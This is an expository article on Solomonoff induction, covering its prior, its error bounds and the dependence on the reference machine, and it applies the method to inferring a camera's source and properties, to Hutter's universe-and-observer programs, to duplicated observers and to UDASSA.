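# Solomonoff Induction and the Problem of Inferring Where Observations Come From

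## How Solomonoff induction predicts from every program

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a possible explanation, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages what the programs would produce next. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff published the idea in the early 1960s, and it helped found algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a description an object can have. No computer can carry out the method exactly. Philosophers and computer scientists use it mostly as an idealised model of learning from data.

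The method receives only a stream of data. The process that produces the stream, perhaps a camera or a person at a keyboard, is its *source*. Nobody tells the predictor what the source is, so it has to infer that from the stream, along with everything else.

### From a webcam to a probability

Suppose a webcam has recorded the view from a window for three years. Its software turns each frame into bits and adds them to the end of a file. Call the file so far x. The task is to give a probability that the next bit is 1. Arbital's online reference entry *Solomonoff induction* uses nearly the same example, in which a robot predicts what it will probably see next from three years of webcam data. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, argued that almost every problem of induction can be treated as extrapolating one very long sequence of symbols.

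A Bayesian predictor begins with a *prior*, a set of probabilities that it holds before any data arrive. To get one, Solomonoff fixed a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run. This is the *reference machine*, U. In the standard modern version it reads its program from one tape and writes output on another, and it cannot go back to change what it has written. The *Solomonoff prior* then gives the string x the probability

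$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and U(p) = x* means that U, running p, prints a string that begins with x. What the program prints after x makes no difference to whether it belongs in the sum, and it may run forever.

The sum includes only programs that would fail to print x without their last bit, since otherwise the same program would count repeatedly with useless bits added to the end. So no program in the sum is the beginning of another. Such a set is called *prefix-free*, and Kraft's inequality guarantees that the programs' weights add up to at most 1, as probabilities must.

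Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the weight 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits by treating all strings of some large length L as equally likely programs. The preference for simplicity follows from this equal treatment and doesn't have to be put in by hand. A program that needs only ℓ bits has 2^(L−ℓ) extensions to length L, and every extension prints the same thing, so the extensions make up a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the total. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that U prints x when coin tosses fill its program tape. A program ten bits longer than another is 1,024 times less likely to be produced by the coin tosses.

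Prediction is then a matter of division:

$$M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

The probability that symbol a comes next is the weight of the programs that print x and then a, divided by the weight of all the programs that print x.

We can work through an update by hand if we assume for now that only three programs exist. Program A has 3 bits and prints 01 repeatedly. Program B has 5 bits and repeats 0110. Program C has 6 bits and repeats 01011.

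| Program | Weight | Output | Share after 01 | Share after 010 | Share after 01011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 bits) | 8/64 | 010101… | 8/11 | 8/9 | 0 |
| B (5 bits) | 2/64 | 01100110… | 2/11 | 0 | 0 |
| C (6 bits) | 1/64 | 0101101011… | 1/11 | 1/9 | 1 |

All three programs fit the data 01. A and C print 0 next and B prints 1, so the probability of 0 is (8 + 1)/11, or 9/11. The next bit is 0, which eliminates B. A and C agree on the fourth bit, so it doesn't change their relative weights. For the fifth bit, A prints 0 and C prints 1, so the probability of 0 is 8/9. If the bit is 1, A is eliminated and C has all the weight. In the full sum, infinitely many other programs also fit the data, so no prediction ever becomes completely certain.

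The odds of A against C stay at 8 to 1 between the third bit and the fifth, because an update removes the programs that failed to match the data and multiplies the weights of the rest by the same factor. Two programs that have printed the same data therefore keep the odds their lengths gave them at the start, however much data there is.

A real webcam has noise in its pixels, and it seems odd to explain noise by a deterministic program. A second form of the prior deals with noise directly. It averages over probability distributions ν that a computer can calculate or at least approximate from below:

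$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here K(ν) is the *description length* of ν, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it (also called Kolmogorov complexity). After data x, Bayes' rule gives the hypothesis ν the share 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)/ξ(x). *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states both forms, which agree up to a constant factor. For example, a deterministic program that reproduces n random bits must contain them, which multiplies its weight by 2^(−n). A distribution that treats the same bits as fair coin tosses introduces the same factor, because it gives them probability 2^(−n).

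Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Mathematicians call a distribution with this shortfall a semimeasure. One can rescale the prior to remove the shortfall, or interpret the missing probability as the chance that the stream ends.

### What the error bound guarantees

The main theorem about Solomonoff induction limits how wrong its predictions can be in total. The proof is short when the stream comes from a deterministic program. Let k be the length of the shortest program that prints the whole stream, and let q_t be the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that in fact arrived at step t. The shortfall 1 − q_t is never more than −ln q_t. Added up over all steps so far, the logarithms collapse into −ln M(x), and M(x) is at least 2^(−k), because the k-bit program is one of the terms in the sum. So

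$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1 - q_t) \le k \ln 2$$

For a source with randomness in it, let μ be the true distribution. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared gaps between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones have a finite expected total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\sum_{a}\big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \le K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

where x_{<t} is the data before step t and O(1) is a constant that depends on the reference machine. The total error over an infinite future is at most about 0.69 times the description length of the true process.

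If a million-bit program prints the stream, the shortfalls add up to at most 693,000. The predictor can therefore give the correct bit a probability below one half at most about 1.4 million times, however long the stream runs. For comparison, a single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has more than seven million bits.

A related guarantee needs no assumption about the source. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows in three lines that, on any string, the method's total logarithmic loss (the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to what happened) exceeds that of any computable rival by less than the number of bits it takes to run the rival on U. Arbital's version includes an exact copy of the reader among the rivals, which starts with very little weight because a person takes many bits to describe. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, his introduction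 to Solomonoff's paper, counts this as a partial solution to the old problem of where a Bayesian's prior should come from, since one distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

The bound is silent about when the errors fall. A stream can run smoothly for years and then change, and the cost of the change was in K(μ) from the beginning. There is a sharper result for the errors still to come after n observations, which Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives as

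$$\big[K(\mu \mid x_{1:n}) + K(n)\big]\ln 2 + O(1)$$

The first term is the length of the shortest description of the true process given the data already seen. Hutter's example is a stream that repeats one image that takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows nearly a million errors. Once the image has appeared, the new bound allows only a handful of further errors, because "repeat what you just saw" is a very short program.

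The known guarantees for any single step are weak. After n ones in a row, the predictor gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is higher when n has a short description. A 0 is therefore more probable after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Both probabilities are tiny, and Rathmanner and Hutter defend the pattern by arguing that simple numbers appear more often in nature and technology. Still, a program that copies a simple stream and departs from it at a simple moment can be short.

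All of these results are about predictions. Hutter says explicitly that the aim is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the true environment. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and say that, from a practical point of view, only predictions matter, not the models behind them. The theorem would hold even if the true process ended with a small share of the weight, as long as the programs holding the rest kept printing the right bits.

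### Programs carry no labels

In the prior, a hypothesis is any program that computes the stream. Very different programs can print the same three years of webcam data. One might calculate the movement of light and matter in a street and read off what reaches a sensor. Such a program has two parts: a universe program that generates a world and an observer program that extracts one data stream from it. Another might work like a video compressor, using rules about how pixels tend to change without modeling the street. A third could store the file bit by bit, which would make the program extremely long. Other programs generate a world in which a computer imitates the camera's output, so the data is a simulated stream.

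The prior depends only on each program's length and output, so the formula doesn't label one of these programs as physics, another as a sensor and another as a simulation. An analyst could sort the surviving programs into such groups and add up the weights in each, and the totals would be the closest thing the method has to a probability that the source is a real camera. Solomonoff induction makes its predictions without this sorting.

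Hutter describes two ways to give the predictor background knowledge y, such as the statement that it is connected to a webcam. The first puts y in front of the data and predicts from the combined string. The second gives y to the machine as an extra input and measures every description length relative to it. Either can improve predictions a great deal by shifting weight between programs, but neither guarantees that y is true, because y is only more bits. A program that imitates a camera inside a simulation can also print the sentence "this is a webcam" or read it from the extra tape, so the predictor must still infer the source.

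### The choice of reference machine

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. The standard defence is the invariance theorem, under which description lengths on two universal machines differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This holds because any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first reads a compiler. If the constant is c bits, the two machines' priors differ by a factor of at most about 2^c.

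That factor can be enormous. For any string, however complicated, there is a universal machine on which its description length is a single bit. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a small example. After ten zeros most people expect another zero, and in an ordinary programming language "print zeros forever" is indeed shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones". On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine the order is reversed, and the predictor expects a one. (The name comes from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things observed so far and to blue things not yet observed.)

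Rathmanner and Hutter reply that such machines are pathological, and propose that a *natural* machine is one with a short compiler on some agreed reference machine. They admit that this is circular, since nobody has agreed on the first machine. Hutter's other reply works better for prediction. He concedes that forecasts from short strings can be arbitrary, but argues that a predictor first given all our scientific knowledge works from a very long string, so the choice among reasonable machines matters much less.

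A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins supports this second reply. Any two Solomonoff priors, once rescaled into proper probability measures, come to agree on the whole future as data accumulate, except on a set of streams to which they give probability zero. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that for any two versions of the predictor, there are streams on which their predictions never converge.

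When predicting the next frame from three years of webcam footage, the dependence on the choice of universal machine seems manageable, because most compilers between machines are short compared with the footage. The dependence is a bigger problem when inferring where the footage came from. Two programs that have printed the same footage keep their prior odds, which depend on the machine. If the machine happens to give simulations short programs and cameras long ones, no amount of footage can correct that bias until the programs' outputs differ.

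### Uncomputability and Neth's dilemma

Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs ever print x. No algorithm can determine this for every program, because some run indefinitely without showing whether they will. One can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−ℓ) for each program of length ℓ that prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but one can never tell how far it still has to rise. Predictions are even harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals, and a ratio can rise or fall as both totals increase.

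Supporters answer that an ideal method can guide practice even if it can't be carried out. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff argued in 2009 that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Rathmanner and Hutter compare the method to perfect chess. A full search of the game tree would produce perfect play, but no machine can perform one. Programs that search a small part of the tree still beat world champions.

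Neth argues that this answer conflicts with the answer about convergence. The argument rests on a 1963 construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. It starts with any predictor that a computer can run and builds a stream of bits, each time adding a bit that the predictor gives at most an even chance of coming next. The stream is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never does better than guessing on it. The product of the probabilities it gives to the bits approaches zero as the stream continues.

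Every computable approximation to Solomonoff induction therefore gives probability zero to some computable stream. Two approximations can give zero to different streams, and then the convergence theorem doesn't cover them, because it requires each to give positive probability to every event that the other does. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that when this requirement fails, one of the two must give positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. So a supporter can rely on the convergence theorem and accept a method that nobody can run, or use approximations and lose the guarantee that the choice of machine eventually stops affecting predictions.

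Neth considers whether one could adopt the ideal prior and use approximations only to report its values, but doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it cannot compute. I think that is right for anything one might build, and the dilemma is serious for engineering. It is less of a problem for thought experiments about an ideal predictor, which assume from the start that the predictor is uncomputable.

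### Whether any prior is universal

Sterkenburg has deeper doubts. Putnam's construction shows that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable pattern. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, tried to get round this in the early 1970s by relaxing "computable" to "approachable from below". This wider class contains a universal member, M. M's probabilities for whole strings meet the relaxed standard, but the predictions derived from them do not.

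Sterkenburg's proof is a variation on Putnam's. It assumes, for contradiction, that the predictions can be approximated from below. A program could then feed the predictor ones until the approximation shows more than an even chance of another one, write a zero, and start again. The approximation must eventually show this because the predictor learns the all-ones stream. The resulting stream is computable, but the predictor gives the wrong symbol more than an even chance infinitely often, which contradicts its guarantee. Similar arguments work at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. Sterkenburg asks why someone who gives up on computability altogether should not use the simpler average over computable distributions, which is equally reliable and has no missing probability.

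Hutter shows that if any computable predictor does well in an environment, M does nearly as well there, even if the environment is not computable. This gives defenders of Solomonoff induction a good answer to the objection that nature may not be computable.

The dispute over simplicity is harder to settle. Sterkenburg argues that the guarantees come from *dominance*, meaning that the average is always at least a fixed fraction of each of its members. Any set of positive weights has this property, with a total excess loss of at most −log w for a hypothesis of weight w, so the guarantees don't require favoring short programs. Hutter counters that no other reasonable weighting improves on 2^(−K) by more than a constant, but a weighting counts as reasonable here only if it has a short program, and which programs are short depends on the choice of machine.

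The choice of weighting matters little for long-run prediction, because every such weighting keeps the total error finite. It matters more for conclusions about the source of the observations. If a program containing a camera and a program containing a simulation have printed the same footage, they differ only in their initial weights, so the case for believing the shorter one is exactly as strong as the case for Occam's razor.

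## A video camera in a computable universe

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2010) works out the division into a universe program and an observer program for a whole universe. The observer is a video camera, which avoids arguments about human minds.

### Two programs and one recording

Call the universe program q. Running on the reference machine U, it writes a string u that encodes everything that ever happens in some universe. Hutter compares u to the data file of a high-resolution 3D film that runs from the big bang to the end of time. The observer program s then reads u as an extra input and writes o, the bits that the camera records:

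$$U(q) = u, \qquad U(s, u) = o$$

When s needs a bit of u that q has not yet written, the machine can run q until that bit appears. The observer program must contain everything about the camera that affects the recording: its position, its orientation and how it turns light into bits. Hutter counts only direct recordings as data. If the camera films an instrument that detects atomic decays, the data are pictures of the instrument, and the decays are part of physicists' interpretation of those pictures.

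A pair (q, s) remains a candidate as long as its output matches every bit of the file so far. Among the matching pairs, Hutter prefers the one with the smallest total length, ℓ(q) + ℓ(s), and predicts future frames by continuing to run it. Together, the two programs form a single program for the camera's stream, so the pair has a weight of about 2^(−ℓ(q)−ℓ(s)) in the Solomonoff prior. Hutter notes that choosing only the shortest pair can in theory give wrong predictions, and that Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by weighting all the programs that fit.

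The idea is older than Hutter's paper. Finney (2005) describes the same two steps of creating a universe and then locating an observer in its output in a mailing-list message, *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, and credits a proposal by Wei Dai. Finney guessed that no other kind of program could produce an observer's experience in so few bits. He also presents this as a strong suspicion in his *Summary of UDASSA*, but neither text proves it. The Solomonoff prior doesn't require the shortest program to divide neatly into a world and an observer. The case for the division is that a program needs to contain the laws of physics only once to account for every frame, whereas a program made of rules about pixels needs extra bits whenever something in the street breaks those rules.

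*Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) gives a probabilistic version. A computable world, which may contain chance, and a computable pointer that tracks one string of bits inside it together fix a probability distribution μ for how the string will continue. If the Solomonoff prior (rescaled to remove its missing probability) generates the bits, then with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) its predictions eventually agree with μ's. Simpler worlds are therefore more likely. Müller uses this result to defend a form of idealism, in which first-person states are fundamental and the physical world is only a pattern that emerges from them. McQueen defends a real external world. Hutter assumes there is one and suggests that a non-trivial q in the best pair might even count as evidence for it. The dispute doesn't affect forecasts of the camera's next frame, because the formula is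 the same on both views.

### A complete description that predicts nothing

If only the length of q mattered, an absurd theory would win. Hutter constructs one by writing the counting numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and joining them together:

$$11011100101110111\ldots$$

A program of a line or two can print this string, and every finite pattern of bits occurs somewhere in it. If the history of our universe is finite and we encode it in bits, the string contains that history without error, so the program is a perfect theory of everything by the usual standard.

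It predicts nothing because every pattern in the string occurs with every possible continuation. The string starts with 11011100, where 110 is followed by 1 the first time and by 0 the second. Someone who has recorded 110, and knows only that the recording comes from somewhere in the string, can't tell which bit comes next. A longer recording doesn't help, because the string contains three years of webcam footage followed by another ordinary morning, and the same three years followed by static. Counting how often each continuation occurs doesn't help either, because all patterns of the same length are equally frequent over the whole string.

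The string becomes useful for prediction once the predictor's place in it is specified. But a pattern of n bits occurs only about once in every 2^n places, so picking out one place takes about n bits. Hutter's example is the list of numbers. Our universe's string u, read as a binary number, is entry number u in the list, so the pointer to it is u itself. The pointer is therefore as long as the universe's string, and the theory with the shortest universe program has one of the longest totals when the pointer is included. Hutter calls such a theory a "theory of nothing". Hutter (2011), in *Observer localization in multiverse theories*, says that including the observer's location is "necessary and sufficient" to avoid the problem.

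A multiverse containing every computable universe does much better by this measure. A short program can generate it by running all programs in alternation and interleaving their outputs. To predict from it, the observer program has to specify which program q generates our universe, extract that universe's bits and then read the camera. The total length is ℓ(q) + ℓ(s) plus a constant, so the multiverse hypothesis is almost no longer than the hypothesis of q alone, but it predicts no better.

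String theory has a mild form of the same problem. Its equations are elegant, but they describe our universe only after someone specifies how the extra dimensions curl up. Hutter guesses that the additional bits needed to specify this make the theory about as long as the standard model of particle physics, which has about 20 measured constants.

### What it costs to locate the camera

In a universe like ours, the pointer is short. Hutter sorts all stars that have ever existed by creation date, which the universe program supplies, and gives the Sun's number in the list. Planets and people can be numbered too.

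| To pick out | Number of candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 3 × 10²² stars | 75 |
| The Earth | 8 planets | 3 |
| One person | 7 billion people | 33 |

The total is 111 bits, or about 14 bytes. Hutter mentions that coordinates would also work but would need somewhat more bits. For example, the observable universe is about 9 × 10²⁶ metres across, so giving a camera's position to the nearest millimetre takes about 100 bits in each of three directions. Giving its recording start time to the nearest millisecond takes about 69 more, which brings the total to only about 370 bits.

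For comparison, Hutter estimates the length of a program for known physics. The equations and constants would fill a page of formal logic, the meanings of the symbols another, and the underlying mathematics a third. A naive program that simulates the universe would take around ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). Hutter calls this a rule-of-thumb guess and conjectures that the shortest program might be only a tenth as long. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky mentions 500 bits for the whole universe, "or whatever the size of the true laws of physics" turns out to be. The 111-bit pointer is less than 0.1% of the length of Hutter's naive program but more than a fifth of Yudkowsky's 500 bits.

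Large universes can still have short total descriptions because the pointer's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of places. Doubling the number of stars adds one bit. A universe with a million times as many stars needs a pointer about 20 bits longer, so its total is shorter if its laws take 21 fewer bits to describe. The string of joined-up numbers fails because it has to be exponentially long to contain our universe, which makes the pointer as long as a description of the universe itself.

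Finney worried that quantum mechanics might bring the problem back. In the many-worlds interpretation, the universe splits at every quantum event, so the number of branches grows exponentially and a pointer to one branch becomes very long. Finney concluded that many-worlds universes seem to contribute essentially nothing to the probability of an observer like us. A universe with a single history avoids the long pointer, but its program would have to contain the result of every random event, so the program is short only if the apparent randomness comes from a small pseudorandom generator.

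Hutter's treatment of chance removes most of this worry. When the universe program and the observer program give probabilities, Hutter compares theories by

$$\ell(Q) + \ell(S) + |\log_2 P(o)|$$

where Q and S are the probabilistic versions of the two programs and P(o) is the probability that they jointly give to the recording. If the randomness is real, a single-history theory has to pay for it in the last term. A many-worlds theory that gives its branches the usual quantum probabilities pays the same amount. Only randomness that affects the recording counts, so the theory pays nothing for quantum events in distant galaxies that the camera never registers.

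Hutter's 111 bits leave out a part of the observer program that is probably longer. Kosoy and Appel point out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that the program also needs a bridge rule, which links states of the modelled physical world to the predictor's observations. For a camera, the rule must translate something like a quantum wavefunction into pixel values. They think it probably takes more bits than the laws of physics do, which seems plausible because the equations of physics contain no terms for lenses, pixels or file formats. Hutter includes the observer's perception in s but doesn't estimate the length of that part.

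Even so, an ideal predictor could predict well despite the length of the bridge rule. Suppose the rule is as long as Hutter's naive program for physics, which brings the total to about 320,000 bits. If the universe is deterministic, the error bound on Solomonoff induction limits the total shortfall in the predictor's probabilities to about 222,000, far less than the number of bits in one webcam frame. Kosoy and Appel consider this argument and reply that practical learning methods can need much more data as hypotheses get longer. For instance, an agent that has to guess a password of n digits may need exponentially many attempts. This is a good reason not to expect real systems to learn in the same way, but the bound still holds for the ideal predictor.

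### The Earth as a moving camera platform

Hutter uses the same method to compare the geocentric and heliocentric models of the planets. The data are the astronomical tables available in 1600, which record positions in the sky as seen from Earth. In the geocentric model, the planets move around a central Earth on epicycles, which are circles whose centres move in circles. The universe program is long because the epicycles need many measured parameters, but the observer program is short because the model already describes the sky from Earth.

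The heliocentric model has a shorter universe program and a longer observer program. To calculate where Mars will appear, the observer program has to subtract the Earth's position from that of Mars and turn the difference into a direction in the sky. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric pair would be shorter exactly when

$$\ell(q_G) - \ell(q_H) > \ell(s_H) - \ell(s_G)$$

where G and H stand for the two models. The simpler universe must save more bits than the coordinate change costs. Hutter gives no figures, but invented ones show how this works. Suppose the universe programs take 3,000 bits for the geocentric model and 2,000 for the heliocentric one, and the observer programs take 200 and 700. The heliocentric model then saves 1,000 bits on the universe and spends an extra 500 on the observer. It is 500 bits shorter overall, which gives it 2^500 times the prior weight.

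Neither model fits perfectly, so Hutter adds a table b of corrections for every bit that a model gets wrong, and compares ℓ(q) + ℓ(b) + ℓ(s). Neither model predicts the positions of cars, so such data would add the same entries to both tables and wouldn't affect the comparison. Copernicus's original model predicted no better than the geocentric one, so its advantage at first was simplicity. Kepler's refinements later made the heliocentric model more accurate, which shortened its table.

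The coordinate change describes the observer, who recorded the tables from the Earth as it moved around the Sun. Nobody in 1600 could leave the Earth to check this, but astronomers inferred its motion and the planets' orbits together from the same records. A predictor can infer the properties of a camera in the same way.

### Inferring the properties of the sensor

Suppose the predictor has settled on one universe program and has three observer programs left. One describes an upright camera in 20 bits. Another describes a mirrored camera, which swaps left and right, in 22 bits. The last describes an upright camera that switches to infrared at dusk, in 30 bits. Realistic programs would be far longer, but only the differences in length affect the comparison, because the length they share cancels out.

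The prior weights are 2^(−20), 2^(−22) and 2^(−30), a ratio of 1,024 to 256 to 1. Before any frames arrive, the upright camera has 1,024/1,281 of the total, or about 80%.

| Observer program | Length | Share before any frames | Share after the first day | Share after infrared frames at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 20 bits | 79.9% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Mirrored | 22 bits | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
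| Upright, infrared from dusk | 30 bits | 0.08% | 0.1% | 100% |

Recording starts in the morning, and a shop sign across the street reads normally. This eliminates the mirrored program, which printed the sign backwards. The other two programs print identical frames, so the odds between them stay at 1,024 to 1 however many frames arrive.

Just before dusk, the predictor gives the switch to infrared a probability of 1 in 1,025. If the next frames are infrared, they eliminate the program for the ordinary upright camera, and the program with the switch has all the weight. If they stay in visible light, they eliminate the program with the switch.

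We can use the predictor's logarithmic loss to measure how hard each fact is to learn. Over the whole day and evening, the loss is 0.3 bits if the camera is upright throughout, 2.3 bits if it is mirrored and 10.3 bits if it switches to infrared. These losses differ by exactly as much as the program lengths do. The predictor incurs the extra loss only once. It predicts the switch on the second evening because the surviving program already contains it.

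Real frames are noisy, so programs assign probabilities to them. Observing a frame multiplies the odds between two programs by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. An empty sky would hardly change the odds between an upright and a mirrored camera, while a readable sign might multiply them by a billion.

Ordinary photographs often contain this kind of evidence. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to tell original Instagram photographs from mirrored copies. One network was right 92% of the time, but it relied partly on traces that JPEG compression leaves near the edges of an image. Training and testing on random crops, which made the most obvious traces less useful, lowered the accuracy to 80%. Removing pictures with text from the training data lowered it to 74%. The remaining cues included which side of a shirt has the buttons and which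 hand holds the neck of a guitar. On photographs from another collection, the networks scored only 55% to 59%, where guessing would score 50%, so some kinds of images contain much less of this evidence than others.

The Solomonoff predictor doesn't have the labelled examples these networks learned from, but it can combine weak evidence from many frames. If each frame favoured the correct orientation by only 4 to 1, ten independent frames would favour it by about a million to 1. Successive frames of one street are not independent, since they show the same buildings, but new people and vehicles keep adding evidence.

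The traces from image processing could show where the mirroring happens. A mirror in front of the lens reverses the scene before the camera processes it, so the traces keep their usual direction. Software that flips the finished picture also reverses the traces. The resulting files differ slightly, so a predictor could learn which set-up produced its data. But if our world filmed by a mirrored camera and a mirror-image world filmed by an unmirrored one produced exactly the same bits, the predictor could not tell them apart.

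Kosoy and Appel consider it a disadvantage that observer programs can include such switches so easily. An event like every pixel turning black is very simple to describe in terms of the data, so a short addition to a program can make it predict almost anything afterwards. The predictor must therefore give weight to the possibility that throwing a towel over the camera will change the laws of physics. This is physically unreasonable, because the towel affects only one small object. The criticism is fair the first time a towel covers the camera. After that, the recording rules out the programs that predicted something else, and the total error bound limits the combined error from all such surprises.

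Many properties of a sensor, such as its tilt, zoom or colour balance, are adjustable quantities. Hutter notes that a smooth model fitted to n data points needs about ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter, plus a constant, because more precision would not noticeably improve the fit. With a million data points, that is about 10 bits per parameter, so the ideal predictor needs few bits to learn a sensor property that changes the recording. A camera with a hundred such settings would add about 1,000 bits to the observer program, as much data as 42 uncompressed pixels.

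## A camera or an observer that is copied

Hutter's observer program follows one camera through one world. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman asked what Solomonoff induction would predict for a robot if someone was about to duplicate its camera. The two cameras would share the same past, so the data recorded before the duplication could not distinguish them.

Shulman also compared the observer program to the "psychophysical laws" proposed by David Chalmers, a philosopher who holds that physics alone doesn't explain consciousness. These laws connect physical states with experiences, much as the observer program connects a generated world with a stream of data. The observer program has no effect on the physical events it reads, so the universe program would print the same history without it. The comparison doesn't imply that cameras have experiences, because a camera's observer program only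 has to find a recording that anybody in that world could open.

### Two cameras with one past

Suppose that at noon a machine copies the whole robot, including its camera, the file x recorded so far and a Solomonoff predictor that reads the file. Robot A is then in a red room and robot B in a green one. Both predictors have the same data, so they make the same forecast for the next frame, although the frames will differ.

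The forecast depends on what the surviving observer programs do at noon. Some follow the camera into the red room, some follow it into the green room, and others stop or keep reading the spot where the original stood. A program that printed both feeds would need two pointers, and neither predictor will receive both feeds. In a later online discussion of Shulman's question, one participant argued that the red and green groups should have roughly equal weight unless one camera is easier to specify. A gigantic iron arrow pointing at one camera could make that camera easier to specify, because describing it as the camera at the arrow's tip may take fewer bits than giving its position.

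Suppose the arrow points at camera A and saves three bits. The rest of the two programs has the same length and cancels out.

| | Camera A, with the arrow | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | 100 bits | 103 bits |
| Prior weight of the pointer | 2^(−100) | 2^(−103) |
| Probability that both predictors give to its feed | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Loss when its first frame arrives | 0.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

The odds are 8 to 1, even though the cameras are physically alike and both feeds will certainly exist. An outsider who knows the whole set-up has no uncertainty left. Once the first frame arrives, each predictor drops the programs that followed the other camera, and the arrow has no further effect.

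Each predictor would have lost one bit with even odds. With 8 to 1 odds they lose 1.67 bits on average, so the arrow makes their forecasts worse overall. Repeated copying would correct this for most of the copies, but copying only once would not. If someone copies every robot in each of 30 rounds, always placing an arrow beside one of the two results, there will be about a billion robots, and most of them will have stood beside the arrow about 15 times. On such a history, a program that assigns 8 to 1 odds each time loses about 50 bits, and one that assigns even odds loses 30. The second program gains a factor of about a million over the first, enough to make up for 20 extra bits of length.

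A landmark can also mislead a predictor without any copying. Another participant in the discussion imagined trillions of identical computers, each running Solomonoff induction on its own input, with a tiny black hole beside one of them. Identifying one of a trillion computers by number takes about 40 bits. If describing the one next to the black hole takes only 25, the predictor on that computer gives this description 2^15 times the weight of the number, or odds of about 33,000 to 1. If somebody then moves the black hole to another computer, the predictor wrongly favours programs that output the other computer's data. This causes a one-time loss of about 15 bits, after which the programs that still fit the predictor's data follow the right computer.

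### Rebuilding the camera from other materials

Shulman also asked whether the forecast would change if engineers were going to rebuild the camera from different materials that work the same way. This depends on how the shortest observer programs identify a camera. A program that identifies it by a certain arrangement of silicon can no longer locate it after the rebuild, while one that identifies it by its function still can. If programs of the first kind are shorter, the predictor predicts that its data will stop. The rebuilt robot still has the old file and keeps receiving frames, so its predictor then rules out those programs.

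*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a post from November 2025, discusses the same issue for conscious minds. Computationalists think that a brain's experiences depend only on the computations it carries out, so a perfect digital simulation would have the same experiences. The post presents an argument against this view from a talk by the writer cube_flipper. The argument assumes that we should form our beliefs by Solomonoff induction, and that our best model of our observations consists of the laws of physics, a bridge from physical states to experiences and a pointer to our location. A bridge that picks out a simple physical quantity, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field, might be short, but a computationalist bridge has to recognise computations however they are built. In a computer, it would have to interpret electrical components as logic gates, gates as machine code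 and machine code as programs, and each layer adds bits. If both bridges fit our experience equally well, and the bridge is also our theory of consciousness, we should prefer the physical one.

The post's author finds the conclusion hard to accept. The step most open to doubt is the claim that computationalist bridges must be longer than purely physical ones. A short general definition of when a physical object carries out a computation would remove most of the extra layers. The author suspects that such a definition exists, but nobody has found it. The author also concedes that even a bridge that used it might not be shorter than a purely physical one. One commenter pointed out that the physical theory would need a new clause for every material if a mind kept changing its hardware.

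An experiment would not easily settle the matter. If surgeons changed the physics of a brain but kept its computations the same, the patient would report feeling no different. A physicalist could reply that the operation had also altered the patient's memory of how things felt before. This dispute does not arise with a camera, since anyone can compare the recordings it made before and after the change.

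### UDASSA: weighing observers by how briefly one can locate them

The pointer that favours camera A is the basis of a general theory of which observer one should expect to be. Wei Dai proposed the theory on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and Finney later summarised it. Its name, UDASSA, combines the Universal Distribution (another name for the Solomonoff prior) with the Absolute Self-Selection Assumption. It applies to *observer-moments*, stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Each moment has a weight, calculated as in the Solomonoff prior but summing only over programs that print a complete description of the moment and then stop. One should expect to be in a moment in proportion to its weight. UDASSA's supporters share Finney's assumption that the shortest such programs generate a world and then point to a place in it.

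For the two robots in their coloured rooms, this again gives 8 to 1. Before they open their eyes, they are in identical moments, and the weights of their two locations add. Two copies with pointers of equal length together have twice the weight of one. If the second copy's pointer is three bits longer, the pair has only 1.125 times the weight of the first copy alone.

If programs locate moments by coordinates in space and time, a mind's weight also depends on the size and speed of the computer running it. Doubling the computer's volume makes the pointer to it one bit shorter. Running the same mind at half speed makes each moment last twice as long, which shortens the pointer by another bit. A mind on a computer with eight times the volume and a quarter of the speed would therefore have 32 times the weight.

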